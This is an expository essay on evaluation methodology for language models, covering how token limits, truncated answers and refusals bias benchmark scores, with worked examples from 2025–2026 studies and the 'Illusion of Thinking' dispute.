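Unlike a safety filter, which removes answers on certain subjects, a token limit cuts off long answers on any subject. Models usually write more on harder questions because these take more steps, and some models write twenty times as much as others on the same question. A single limit therefore cuts off more answers on harder questions and more answers from wordy models.

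The same thing can happen across several attempts at one question. A model that is stuck may keep trying until it runs out of tokens, and most of its truncated attempts would have been wrong. If it instead finds the answer early and runs out of tokens while checking it, most would have been right. So truncated answers are often missing not at random, and the direction of the bias can differ between models.

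### Scores at different token limits

Changing the token limit is the most direct way to find out how much it matters. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, on the 1,319 school arithmetic word problems of the GSM8K test. The model answered them at seven different limits, with the same prompts and scoring rule each time. The *truncation rate* is the share of answers cut off by the limit.

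| Token limit | Truncation rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.0% | 0.08% |
| 16 | 100.0% | 1.36% |
| 64 | 100.0% | 2.27% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

Accuracy is close to its plateau at 512 tokens. It rises by 40 points when the limit goes from 256 to 512 tokens, but by only 1.14 points, or 15 questions, when the limit doubles again to 1,024. A researcher who chose 256 would have reported a mediocre score for a model that gets nine in ten of these questions right.

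The row for 256 tokens also shows that a truncated answer can still contain the correct result. Only 538 of the 1,319 answers finished, but 680 were correct, so at least 142 of the correct answers were truncated, presumably after the model had already given its result. Dropping every answer whose stop reason indicates truncation would discard these correct answers.

Verma advises setting the limit on a separate sample of questions, raising it until the truncation rate is near zero and the score changes by no more than a tolerance fixed in advance. The chosen limit applies only to that model, task, prompt format and reasoning mode. When Verma switched on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode and kept the 256-token limit, the reasoning took up all 256 tokens on average, no answer followed, and accuracy was 8.4%. Anyone who compared the two modes at that limit would conclude that reasoning lowers the model's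 accuracy on school arithmetic by 43 points.

Mistakes of this kind occur in real evaluations. *CleanScore* (2026), which compares models' scores on public test questions with their scores on fresh versions, initially measured 71.0% on GSM8K for another small model, Qwen2.5-7B. With a setting that eliminated truncation, the score was 93.0%, close to the published figure. A score 20 points below other published results is a good reason to check the stop reasons before looking for other explanations.

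Some findings don't depend much on the token limit. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, studied which mathematics problems are hard for a small model, meaning that it solves them in at most a tenth of its attempts. They sampled 128 attempts at each of 1,023 problems with a limit of 1,024 tokens, then again with 5,120. The truncation rate fell from 9.6% to 3.2%. The two sets of hard problems had an overlap of 0.898 (the number of problems in both sets divided by the number in either). Two runs with the same limit had an overlap of 0.877, so raising the limit changed the set no more than repeating the experiment did.

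That comparison with a repeat run is worth copying, because any two runs of a language model will differ somewhat. Chakma and colleagues note as a limitation that they varied the token limit only when testing the model, which they had trained with the 1,024-token limit throughout.

### Qwen3.8-27B at 128,000 and 250,000 tokens

Much higher limits can still cut off a reasoning model. In *GVS5H*, Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model writes better code when fresh copies of it plan the work and carry it out in stages, with one copy acting as manager. For comparison, each model also attempted 100 hard programming problems five times each, with a single call per attempt, for a total of 500 runs per model. In these single-call runs, Qwen3.8-27B, a more recent relative of Verma's model, wrote about 74,000 tokens per problem, more than twenty times as many as OpenAI's GPT-5.6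 Luna.

Gao and colleagues first ran Qwen3.8-27B with a limit of 250,000 tokens. To get its score at 128,000, the limit for the other models, they cut the stored outputs at that point, extracted the code again and rescored it. This works because the server enforces the limit and the model's input doesn't include it, so the first 128,000 tokens are the same as they would have been in a real run at the lower limit. The difference between the two scores is due to the limit alone, with no random variation between runs. A single run at the highest feasible limit also gives the score at every lower limit.

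| | 128,000 tokens | 250,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 500 | 500 |
| Reached the limit | 150 | 124 |
| Contained no code | 35 | 21 |
| Solved the problem | 334 | 350 |
| Score if runs without code count as failures | 334/500 = 66.8% | 350/500 = 70.0% |
| Score over runs with code | 334/465 = 71.8% | 350/479 = 73.1% |

Of the 150 runs truncated at the 128,000-token limit, 115 contained code, because the model had written out a complete solution and then kept checking it. Only the 35 runs without code count as missing answers.

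Scoring those 35 as failures assumes that the model would have solved none of them with a higher token limit. Leaving them out assumes that it would have solved them at the same rate as the others, which is about 25 of the 35. When the limit was nearly doubled, the number of runs that produced code rose by only 14 and the number solved rose by 16. The resulting score of 70.0% is 3.2 points above the missing-as-failure score and 1.8 points below the complete-case score.

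The token limit also caused some failures that don't look like missing answers. Under the benchmark's original grading, 13 runs passed at 250,000 tokens but failed when cut off at 128,000. Eight of them had no code at the lower limit. The other five had code that didn't work, so an analysis that treats only empty answers as missing would count them as ordinary mistakes. For the same reason, the usual worst-case bounds (66.8% to 73.8% if only the 35 are treated as missing) aren't guaranteed to contain the score at the higher limit, although they do here.

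The score without a token limit is unknown. At 250,000 tokens, 124 runs were still going, and the limit could not be raised much further because the model can hold only 262,144 tokens, including the prompt. Of the 21 runs without code, eight had become unstable and used up the whole allowance. If those eight count as failures and the other 13 would all have succeeded with more tokens, the score would be 363 out of 500, or 72.6%, which is still below the complete-case score of 73.1%. The complete-case score could be right only if more tokens would also have fixed some of the faulty code in other runs.

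With a manager, the same model solved 28 of the 35 problems for which a single call had produced no code (80%), and 434 of the other 465 (93%). The 35 problems were therefore harder than average, though most were within the model's ability. They account for 5.6 points of the 25.6-point improvement that Gao and colleagues report for this model. The other 20 points come from problems for which the single call did produce code, so truncation isn't the main reason for the improvement.

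But the rule for missing answers can change Qwen3.8-27B's rank. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 70.4% in single calls and never reached the limit. It leads Qwen3.8-27B by 3.6 points if runs that produced no code count as failures, and trails by 1.4 points if those runs are excluded. Each model's margin of error is around five points, so neither order is well established, though a leaderboard would still rank one model above the other.

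### Rules for truncated answers

Counting truncated answers as wrong is simple and keeps the same questions in every model's score. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), which tests models on legal documents, gives no credit to a truncated answer that lacks final labels, but still counts it in the denominator. It records these answers separately from requests that returned nothing. The rule hardly affects its results, because six evaluations of Qwen models with reasoning on contained only seventeen truncated answers in total. According to the study, the mathematics benchmark MathArena considers changing the API provider and running the model again when truncation is frequent. This makes sense if the provider is imposing its own limit.

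Lee and Kang (2026), in *LatentMD*, leave out truncated answers. Their benchmark tests whether models correctly open and close code blocks in documents written in Markdown, a simple formatting language. A document cut off inside a block leaves that block unclosed, which the benchmark counts as an error, so scoring it would blame the model for an error caused by the token limit.

Leaving out truncated answers means that models are no longer compared on the same documents. It removed 12 to 13% of the answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and none from GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. Lee and Kang attribute the truncation to longer outputs and repetition loops. A longer document probably has more code blocks and so more chances to get one wrong. If so, the exclusion removes the documents on which Gemini was most likely to fail, and its measured failure rate is too low. Worst-case bounds on that rate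 would be 12 to 13 percentage points wide for Gemini and would have zero width for the other two models.

A comparison of two conditions can avoid part of this problem by keeping only the questions whose answers finished in both. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) measures how much worse models answer questions about a video when they have to work through a conversation of several turns. Eight of its 18 models never hit the limit in conversation. For the others, the study repeated the analysis using only questions with no truncated answer in any condition, which left at least 9,071 of 10,023 questions per model. The average drop was 21.9 points, compared with 21.8 when all questions were included.

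The result was stable partly because few questions had to be excluded. A lower token limit would have excluded mostly conversations with long replies. This would have made the effect look smaller than it was, because the average drop was only 11.6 points among questions where the model's earlier replies were shortest.

*CleanScore* applied the same rule to three small models with more truncation. Its estimate of the gap between public and fresh questions barely changed for two of them (from 4.5 to 4.3 points and from 1.8 to 1.6). For the third, OLMo-2-7B, which had a truncation rate of 25.3%, the gap changed sign, from 1.5 points to −0.8, though both values are small.

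Some evaluators keep the affected scores and warn readers about them. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking in Space*, tested 23 models that had to explore photographed rooms to answer questions about them. They count a question as unanswered if the response is truncated, gets stuck in a loop or times out. If this happens to over 15% of a model's responses in one setting, they mark the score, leave it out of the ranking and don't use it to calculate differences.

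The mark warning of truncated answers prevents some wrong conclusions. Qwen3.5-9B scored 37.9% with no truncated answers when it was given no pictures. It scored 15.4% when it was given pictures from a random walk through the rooms, but 62.8% of its responses in that setting were truncated. Without the mark, the pictures would appear to have more than halved the model's score. Readers would also overestimate the lead of the six proprietary models, none of which had any truncated answers.

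A 15% threshold for flagging truncation still misses some doubtful comparisons. Cosmos-Reason1, a small model, surprisingly scored lower when it saw the ideal route (25.9%) than when it explored by itself (31.0%). None of its responses were truncated when it explored, but 11.5% were when it saw the route, which was too few for the result to be flagged. If the truncated responses had scored like the rest, the 25.9% would have been about 29.3%, and the gap would have shrunk by two-thirds. In a comparison between settings, the difference in truncation rates matters more than whether either rate passes a fixed threshold.

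The bias from truncation depends on how many answers are cut off and how much they differ from the rest. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) accounts for both by multiplying the truncation rate by the gap in pass rates between truncated answers and the rest, and it flags a result if the product is 0.04 or more. This has the same form as the bias formula for complete-case analysis. For Qwen3.8-27B at 128,000 tokens, 7% of runs had no code and so a pass rate of zero, compared with 71.8% for the rest. The product is 0.05, which matches the 5-point difference between the two scores in the table.

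Comparing the scores of truncated and complete answers requires only the results file, and it is a good test of whether the choice between keeping and dropping truncated answers matters. It can't show how the truncated answers would have scored if they had finished, so if the choice does matter, only a run with a higher limit will show which option was closer to the result without truncation.

How much a truncated answer reveals also depends on the task. Wang and colleagues' benchmark includes tests of whether models refuse harmful requests and whether they follow detailed writing instructions. The first few sentences of a reply often show whether the model has refused, but they can't show whether a 600-word essay ends with the required sentence.

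### Limits that belong to the task, and answers that never end

Whether a cut-off answer should score zero depends on what the test is meant to measure. If a company will pay for at most 128,000 tokens per problem, an answer that needs more is no use to it, and 66.8% is the correct score for Qwen3.8-27B. Zero is also the right score in a study that compares models at equal output budgets. For several of the models that Gao and colleagues tested, including Claude Fable 5 and the two GPT-5.6 models, 128,000 tokens is also the most the provider allows in one response, so a customer can't buy a longer one.

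Lee and Kang chose the 7,168-token limit in *LatentMD* because one of their nine models, Gemma-2-9B, can hold only about 8,000 tokens including the prompt. The limit also cut off answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose users have no reason to accept it. The question here is how the model's finished documents turn out, so the truncated ones are missing data. Running Gemini again with a higher limit would recover many of them. The models would then have unequal limits, but that seems harmless for this question.

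If the token limit is part of the task, there's a good case for telling the model about it. The usual setting cuts off the text without warning, so the model can't plan its answer to fit. Anthropic offers a separate task budget that is shown to the model, but developers have to switch it on. Scores with a hidden limit and with a visible one measure different abilities, even if the number of tokens is the same.

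Some answers wouldn't finish under any limit. In one of the eight unstable runs, Qwen3.8-27B repeated the same question to itself 7,743 times. The API gives a loop the same stop reason as an answer that needed another paragraph, so you can't tell them apart from the log alone. A search for repeated passages will find most loops. Raising the limit also helps to separate the two, but it uses many tokens. Of the 150 runs that reached 128,000 tokens, only 26 finished by themselves before 250,000.

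For most purposes, a response that loops until it reaches the token limit is a failure, because a user would get the same loop and more tokens would only cost more. An answer cut off one line before its conclusion is a much better candidate for missing data. Excluding every truncated response treats the two alike, and so gives a model that often loops a higher score than its users' experience would support.

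### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, a token limit became the subject of a public argument about whether language models can reason. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple that newspapers covered widely, tested reasoning models on puzzles whose difficulty the researchers could increase step by step. Its best-known puzzle is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 8 disks need 255 moves and 10 need 1,023.

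The models had to write out every move, and a program checked the list. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 could use up to 64,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues analysed 25 samples for each puzzle size, after filtering them for the requested format. The models did well with few disks, began to fail at 7 or 8, and then solved almost none of the puzzles. As the puzzles approached this point, the models also began to use fewer reasoning tokens, although they had plenty left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models' reasoning has a fundamental limit.

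Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days that the failures came from the design of the experiment. The first version of this comment assumed that a model has to write out the complete list of moves so far at every step. At 10 tokens per move, a solution with *M* moves then takes

10(1 + 2 + … + M) = 5M(M + 1) tokens.

Six disks (63 moves) would need about 20,000 tokens and seven disks (127 moves) about 81,000. The 64,000-token limit would therefore cut the models off at almost exactly the size where Shojaee and colleagues saw them fail. If that were right, the collapse would have been caused by truncation.

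Readers pointed out that on large puzzles, models go straight to the final list of moves instead of writing it out at every step, and Lawsen corrected the calculation. A solution written once takes about 10 tokens per move, or 2,550 for 8 disks and 40,950 for 12. The list first exceeds the limit at 13 disks, where it takes 81,910 tokens. The reasoning before the list also uses tokens, but the list for 8 disks takes up only 4% of the limit. By Lawsen's own corrected figures, the models failed well before the limit could have stopped them.

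In the corrected comment, Lawsen keeps the same conclusion but now argues that models understand the solution and choose not to write it all out. As evidence, Lawsen cites outputs from someone else's replication, in which a model gave part of the solution and added "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". This argument is much weaker than the original one because a few quoted replies don't show how many of the failures happened this way, whereas a token limit cuts off every answer that reaches it.

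Shojaee and colleagues responded in a revised version of their paper. They removed puzzles with more than 12 disks, where the limit could matter, and reported when the first wrong move occurred. With 8 disks it was typically around move 40 of 255, and with about 10 disks it was within roughly the first 100 moves. The limit would only apply tens of thousands of tokens later, so it can't explain errors that early. This evidence, which came from reading the answers rather than from the scores, is the strongest in the dispute against truncation as the explanation.

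Another part of Lawsen's criticism was right. Some versions of a second puzzle, River Crossing, had no solution, and the original experiment counted these as failures by the models. Unsolvable puzzles don't belong in the denominator of a solution rate, because no model could solve them. The revised paper drops the larger versions of River Crossing but reports that the models mostly failed on much smaller ones.

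Later experiments found the same collapse when the token limit could not explain it. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, repeated the Tower of Hanoi test with up to 8 disks and a limit of 30,000 tokens. They saw no truncation, but success still fell to nearly zero. Their paper repeats Lawsen's uncorrected assumption, under which an 8-disk solution would take more than 300,000 tokens. Their own result is good evidence against that assumption, because if it were true, the limit would have cut off every 8-disk attempt that got far enough. They ran each test only once, so the exact point of collapse is uncertain.

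They also let two models make one move at a time through a program that kept track of the disks, so no single reply had to be long. The models failed even earlier than before, often by returning to positions they had already visited. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. Over ten trials per size, it still began to fail at around 8 disks, and the researchers concluded that output length was at most part of the explanation. But the same model solved River Crossing puzzles with 100 pairs of travellers once they had excluded the impossible versions.

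All these models date from 2025, so the results are weak evidence of what current ones can do. The dispute is still instructive because publishing the stop reason for each attempt would have answered its first question immediately. The stop reason and the position of the first illegal move together classify the attempts as follows.

| Stop reason | List of moves | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| `max_tokens` | no illegal move before the cut | truncated, outcome unknown |
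| `max_tokens` | illegal move before the cut | already failed, so the limit made no difference |
| `end_turn` | illegal move | failed |
| `end_turn` | legal moves, but incomplete | the model stopped early |
| `end_turn` | legal and complete | solved |

If every failure at 8 disks had the stop reason `end_turn`, the limit didn't cut off any of them. If some had `max_tokens`, the researcher could count how many were still legal when they were cut off, and only those would count as missing answers. Answers that the format filter rejects need to be counted separately, because an answer that stops halfway through the list may fail the filter and drop out of the analysis.

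Stop reasons can't settle Lawsen's second argument, because a model that makes a mistake at move 40 and one that writes 100 correct moves and then declines to continue both finish with `end_turn`. The list of moves distinguishes the two cases but doesn't show why the second model stopped. It might have been able to finish but kept its answer short, or it might have lost track and made an excuse to stop. The fall in reasoning tokens on the larger puzzles fits either explanation.

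To find out, a researcher has to change the request, and each change tests something slightly different. Asking for a few moves at a time removes the reason to be brief, but it also means the model no longer has to keep a long plan in order. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy in a small number of trials, each using under 5,000 tokens. This shows that the models know a famous algorithm, but not that they could carry out its 32,767 moves without a mistake, which is much closer to what the original experiment was trying to measure.

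## Refusals in questionnaires on models' opinions and preferences

A questionnaire about a model's opinions or preferences has no correct answers, so a researcher can't score a refusal as wrong. They can drop it, count it as an answer, or, as most early studies did, press the model until it picks an option.

### Forced choice

The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire that places people on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. It has 62 statements, each with four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found 12 earlier papers that had used the test on language models. Ten of them used *forced-choice prompting*, an added instruction designed to make the model pick one of the options.

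Röttger and colleagues gave the test to ten models without any such instruction. Even the most compliant model, the first version of Mistral 7B, gave invalid answers to 15 of the 62 statements. Three of the four GPT models never gave a valid answer, and the fourth gave only one.

Few of the invalid answers were refusals. Two of the researchers read 100 invalid answers and found that 63% argued for both sides, 22% argued for one side and 6% refused. The answers that argued for one side did show a leaning, but the scoring program couldn't record it because it searched only for the four labels.

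The researchers then added increasingly forceful instructions, from "Only answer with the label" to a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. The first version of Mistral 7B now answered everything. The GPT-4 models still gave almost no valid answers. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped answering when the prompt contained threats.

Forced choice removes the missing data by changing the question. Without it, the researcher is asking what the model says about a statement, and "there are good arguments on both sides" is a perfectly good reply. With it, the researcher is asking which option the model picks when nothing else is allowed. The forced answers can fill the gaps in the unforced ones only if the model has a leaning that it withholds in one case and reveals in the other. (Resending a refused question until the model answers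 has a similar problem.)

Researchers can check for such a leaning by forcing a choice in another format. Röttger and colleagues asked Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 to take a clear stance in free text, such as a blog post. On 23 statements for Mistral and 19 for GPT-3.5, the model mostly agreed when it picked a label and mostly disagreed when it wrote free text. No statement showed the opposite pattern. Mistral had left only 15 statements unanswered in the unforced test, so at least 8 of its 23 reversals were on statements it had answered without being forced. A table with no missing answers therefore doesn't guarantee a stable opinion, although all ten models date from 2023 and current ones may be more consistent.

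A scoring rule can also make refusals look like uncertainty. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) gave 28 models moral dilemmas with two possible actions, asking each dilemma in six forms. They told models that had refused not to say that a language model can't answer moral questions, and they excluded any invalid answers that remained. If a model gave no valid answer to one form of a dilemma, they set the probability of each action to 0.5 for that form. A model that always picks the first action in four forms and refuses in the other two therefore gets an average probability of (4 × 1 + 2 × 0.5) / 6 = 0.83 for that action, instead of 1. A model that refuses in all six gets 0.5, the same as a model that picks at random, and the researchers interpret values near 0.5 as moral uncertainty. The effect is probably small here, because a simple instruction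 was enough to get answers from the models that had refused.

### Refusal rates across five ways of asking

The best evidence on how refusals depend on the question comes from Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, an August 2026 study of model welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests that matter morally. Hung chose 15 outcomes that a model might care about, such as shutdown or losing its memory between conversations, and put them to eight models five times each through five instruments, or prompt formats:

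- A forced choice between two described states.
- A prediction by the model of which state it would choose.
- A quantitative ramp, which offers points at a rising cost, graded in numbers, and records where the model stops collecting them.
- A qualitative ramp, which does the same with the cost graded in words.
- An exchange rate, which asks directly how much of one outcome the model would trade for another.

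The study included 11,528 calls, 128 of which were part of an open-ended interview that produced no scores. Hung sorted the other 11,400 into six response categories and recorded truncation separately. The table shows the percentage of each model's calls in each category, with two small categories, hedges and deflections, combined.

| Model | Valid | Refusal | Hedge or deflection | Malformed | Error |
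|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 98.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 98.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.3 | 18.4 | 3.6 | 14.7 | 0.0 |
| Hermes 3 | 37.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 54.3 | 5.8 |

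The share of valid answers also depended on the instrument. When asked for an exchange rate, the models gave valid answers 71.9% of the time and refused 8.6% of the time. On the qualitative ramp, 92.3% of the answers were valid. Hung concludes that a refusal rate depends on both the model and the instrument, so a rate measured with one instrument is weak evidence of how the same model will respond to another.

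The published percentages support this more strongly than the averages suggest. The exchange-rate instrument had a refusal rate of 8.6% over 2,400 calls, or about 206 refusals. The seven models other than Claude refused only about 27 times in the whole study, so at least 179 of the 206 refusals came from Claude. Claude therefore refused at least about 60% of its 300 exchange-rate calls, compared with at most 7% of its calls on the other four instruments combined. A researcher who had used only the exchange rate would have described Claude as a model that usually declines to discuss its preferences. But the exchange-rate question alone doesn't cause refusals, because the other models almost never refused it.

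Hung had tried to avoid this problem by screening each model with 50 prompts before the study. Models had to engage with at least half of the prompts to be included, and all eight did. Claude would have failed if the screen had consisted of exchange-rate questions.

Some of the valid answers may be refusals in another form. Every exchange rate Claude did give was exactly zero, as were 96% of Gemini's. A zero could mean that the model wouldn't trade any amount of one outcome for the other, or that it declined to compare the two. If the zeros are refusals, Gemini's refusal rate on this instrument is close to 100% rather than zero.

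### When refusals remove whole models

Hung describes a refusal as evidence about the instrument, not a missing value to drop. The table of response categories follows that principle, but the main statistical analysis couldn't, because its method for dividing the variation in scores between models, instruments and outcomes needs a score for every combination of model, instrument, outcome and repeat. Of the 3,000 combinations, 158 had no score. Following a rule fixed in advance, Hung kept the largest complete subset that included every instrument and outcome, which meant removing Claude, Hermes and Llama altogether.

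Excluding the three models raised the loss from 5.3% of the cells to 37.5%, even though 967 of their 1,125 cells contained usable scores. Llama was excluded because of about five missing cells out of 375. The causes also differed, since Hermes often hit the token limit, while Claude's constant zeros left no ranking of outcomes to analyse.

The main result is that 87.6% of the difference between models in how they rank the outcomes depends on the instrument. Hung recalculated this figure leaving out one model at a time and got between 78.4% and 92.5%. But that check used only the five remaining models, so it can't show how including the other three would have affected the result.

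The direction of any bias is hard to guess. Claude's refusals depended so much on the instrument that including Claude might raise the instruments' share above 87.6%. The correlations between the models' average rankings suggest the opposite. Retained models all correlate with each other at 0.62 or higher, and no removed model correlates above 0.60 with any retained one. The analysis therefore kept the models that most resemble each other. This leaves fewer differences between models that hold across instruments, which could make the instruments' share look too large. Hermes may correlate weakly because its data are so noisy, but noise doesn't explain Llama's weak correlations, since its data were nearly complete. A method that tolerates empty cells, such as restricted maximum likelihood, could have kept Llama in the analysis.

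A researcher can also keep the models and drop questions. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compares models with respondents to the European Social Survey, and its main analysis leaves out any question that at least one model refused completely. These included questions about the respondent's own position between left and right and about whether women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment, the two that people skipped most often. Dropping questions allows the models to be compared on the same set, but it removes some of the most sensitive ones.

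The selection of models also affects studies of elections. In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026) compared five polls with predictions that models made almost daily in 2024 of how favourably voters would view Kamala Harris and Donald Trump. Gemini 1.0 Pro and GPT-4 gave no usable percentages for either candidate, and Claude 3 Haiku gave none for Harris. All nine remaining models overestimated Harris's favourability, by 10 to 40 points. For Trump the errors were smaller, and their direction depended on the poll.

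Parikh and colleagues warn that the models left in the panel may be those most willing to make confident forecasts, which could go with larger errors. All nine remaining models overestimated Harris, so the worst-case bounds for the full panel are 9 and 12 out of 12. Most of the panel therefore erred in the same direction, whatever the three missing models would have predicted. The size of the typical error is less certain. Gemini 1.0 Pro did answer about Harris when it had internet access, and its predictions were then among the least biased. If the offline version would have done as well, leaving it out overstates the panel's typical error.

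### Modal answers and multiple specifications in GYROval

When only a few answers are missing, a researcher can fill the gaps and see whether the result changes. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) gave 20 models 224 short scenarios, each with two acceptable options representing opposing cultural values, such as obedience and self-determination. A model's score is the share of its answers on one side. The study tests whether the models keep the same ranking when their role, the topic, the language or the sampling temperature (the randomness of the output) changes. It measures consistency with Kendall's W, which is 1 when the rankings are identical.

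Of 148,500 English responses, 2,658 (1.8%) were unusable. Only 51 were explicit refusals, and most of the rest were blank or unreadable. The main analysis excluded all 2,658. As a check, the researchers replaced each missing answer with the *modal answer*, the one the model gave most often to the same scenario. This changed W by at most 0.0051 in any result.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the imputation could hardly have changed anything. Suppose a model answers a scenario in 20 of 30 runs. If 12 answers are A and 8 are B, filling the ten gaps with A raises A's share from 60% to 73%, but if all 20 answers are A, the share stays at 100%. Almost all of Didenko and colleagues' cases were of the second kind, because they ran the main test at temperature 0, where the median model gave the same answer about 99.5% of the time.

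The check also missed 38 cases in which a model gave no usable answer to a scenario in any of its 30 runs, and so had no modal answer. These cases make up 1,140 of the 2,658 missing responses, and the number imputed, 1,518, equals the remainder. Alice AI LLM, YandexGPT and YandexGPT-Lite each account for 11 of the cases, and gpt-oss-120b for the other five. Failure in all 30 runs of a scenario suggests a reaction to its content, so these responses are the most likely to be missing not at random.

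Worst-case bounds can account for missing responses. For a model with 11 scenarios missing out of 225 (one appeared twice by mistake), the bounds on its overall score are 4.9 points apart. The 20 models' scores span 28.8 points, so neighbouring models differ by about 1.5 points on average, and the missing responses could move a model by roughly three places. That matters only in the middle of the ranking, where Didenko and colleagues already advise against interpreting small differences.

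They also repeated the analysis under multiple specifications, running every combination of several defensible choices and reporting the range of results. The choices were whether to keep the duplicate scenario, which of two ways to average the scores, and whether to keep scenarios with fewer than five valid answers. Agreement between the rankings in different roles ranged from 0.716 to 0.741 on one value scale and from 0.504 to 0.514 on the other. Agreement stayed well above chance in every case, so the conclusion didn't change.

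The paper counts 48 specifications, but it reports ranges for six results with eight specifications each, so the 48 may be a total across results rather than the number of ways it analyses any one of them. Only some of the choices concern missing answers, and none treats a refusal as a separate answer or assigns it a worst-case value.

### Refusal as an answer or as missing data

Suppose a model agrees with 40 statements, disagrees with 20 and refuses to answer 40. If refusal is treated as its own category, the result is 40% agreement, 20% disagreement and 40% refusal, with no missing data. If refusals are treated as missing data about an underlying opinion, the model agrees with 67% of the statements it answered, and the worst-case bounds on its true rate of agreement are 40% and 80%.

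The first approach assumes that the study is about what models do when people ask them questions. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) takes this approach in an experiment with 7,500 conversations and six AI systems. It measures whether a system answers separately from the position it takes. On abortion, Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost never answered anyone else. Excluding the refusals would have based the description of Claude's stance on abortion almost entirely on its conversations with strong conservatives, and the analysis would have missed the main finding.

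Treating refusal as a category also assumes that researchers can recognise refusals consistently. Timoneda counts an answer that takes no position as a refusal. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a study of the Swedish election, uses five categories for stance and a sixth for refusal, and counts a balanced answer as neutral. Röttger and colleagues classified the same answer as invalid. Refusal rates from the three studies therefore can't be compared directly.

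Didenko and colleagues object to treating refusals as evidence of values, because refusals partly reflect regulation and safety policies, which vary between countries. This is a good reason not to place a refusal between obedience and self-determination, but a weaker objection to counting refusals separately, since a developer's policy is part of what Timoneda wants to measure.

The missing-data approach assumes that the model has a preference whether or not it answers. Survey researchers usually make this assumption about people. *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (Lafférs et al., 2026) estimates correlations from about zero to 0.5 between people's reluctance to respond and their answers. Its method can then correct for the people who never responded. For a model, the nearest equivalent of reluctance might be how much pressure it needs before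 it answers. But pressure also changes the question, and Llama 2 gave fewer answers under more pressure.

Hung's results give some idea of when models have a stable preference to recover. The rankings from the forced choice and the qualitative ramp had a correlation of −0.29, so the missing answer on one instrument can't be inferred from an answer on the other. The outcomes differed a lot, though. On a scale where 1 means that the differences between models would fully reappear with new instruments, human oversight scored 0.894 and weight deletion scored 0. Estimating a missing answer about human oversight is therefore reasonable, whereas for weight deletion there may be no consistent preference to estimate. (These figures come from the five models that rarely refused, so they may not apply to Claude.)

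Missing-data methods are easier to defend when the researcher defines the missing answer as the one the model would give under a particular forced-choice prompt, because the researcher can then collect those answers and compare them. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, tested models on choices between social groups, with and without a neutral option such as "Prefer not to answer". The models made fewer definite choices when they had the option, but those choices were still highly skewed. If the skew is the same with and without the option, the bias formula for complete-case analysis implies that the choices the option removed were equally skewed, so a high rate of neutral answers does not show that a model is unbiased.

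For most questionnaires, counting refusals separately is the better default, because it doesn't assume that a refusal hides an opinion. Blank, truncated and malformed replies need different treatment. In GYROval, a model that chose option A in 29 runs and returned a blank in the thirtieth had almost certainly lost an A, so it is sensible to treat that blank as missing data. Even when refusals are counted separately, comparing the opinions that models express is a problem, because those opinions come only from the questions each model answered. To address this, Timoneda also calculates bounds on the effect of that selection.

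## Tests of bias and safety that drop refused answers

Refusals are easier to interpret in tests of bias and safety than in opinion questionnaires, where nobody knows whether a refusal hides an opinion. In bias and safety tests, refusing is usually part of the behaviour under study. A model that answers questions about one nationality but refuses the same questions about another treats the two differently, even if its answers are fair. Many researchers still delete refusals before scoring the replies.

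### Refusals about North Koreans and Americans

Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, measured what this deletion removes. They collected two sets of 360 replies from three small open-weight models (Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral). Every prompt described an American or a North Korean with a current or past mental health condition. For one set, the researchers asked how the model would feel about situations such as renting the person a room or working with them. For the other, they asked what someone should do in a practical decision, such as allocating housing assistance or tasks at work.

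The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if it contained "I cannot", "I can't" or "I'm not able", or was shorter than 50 characters. They then read all 67 matches in the set about feelings and rejected four, which were real answers that contained one of the phrases. A bigger problem was that the original search matched "can't" only with a straight apostrophe, and Llama used a curly one in 20 refusals about North Koreans in the set about decisions. That search would have found 38 refusals instead of 58, and most of the difference between the nationalities would have disappeared.

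All 154 confirmed refusals came from Llama.

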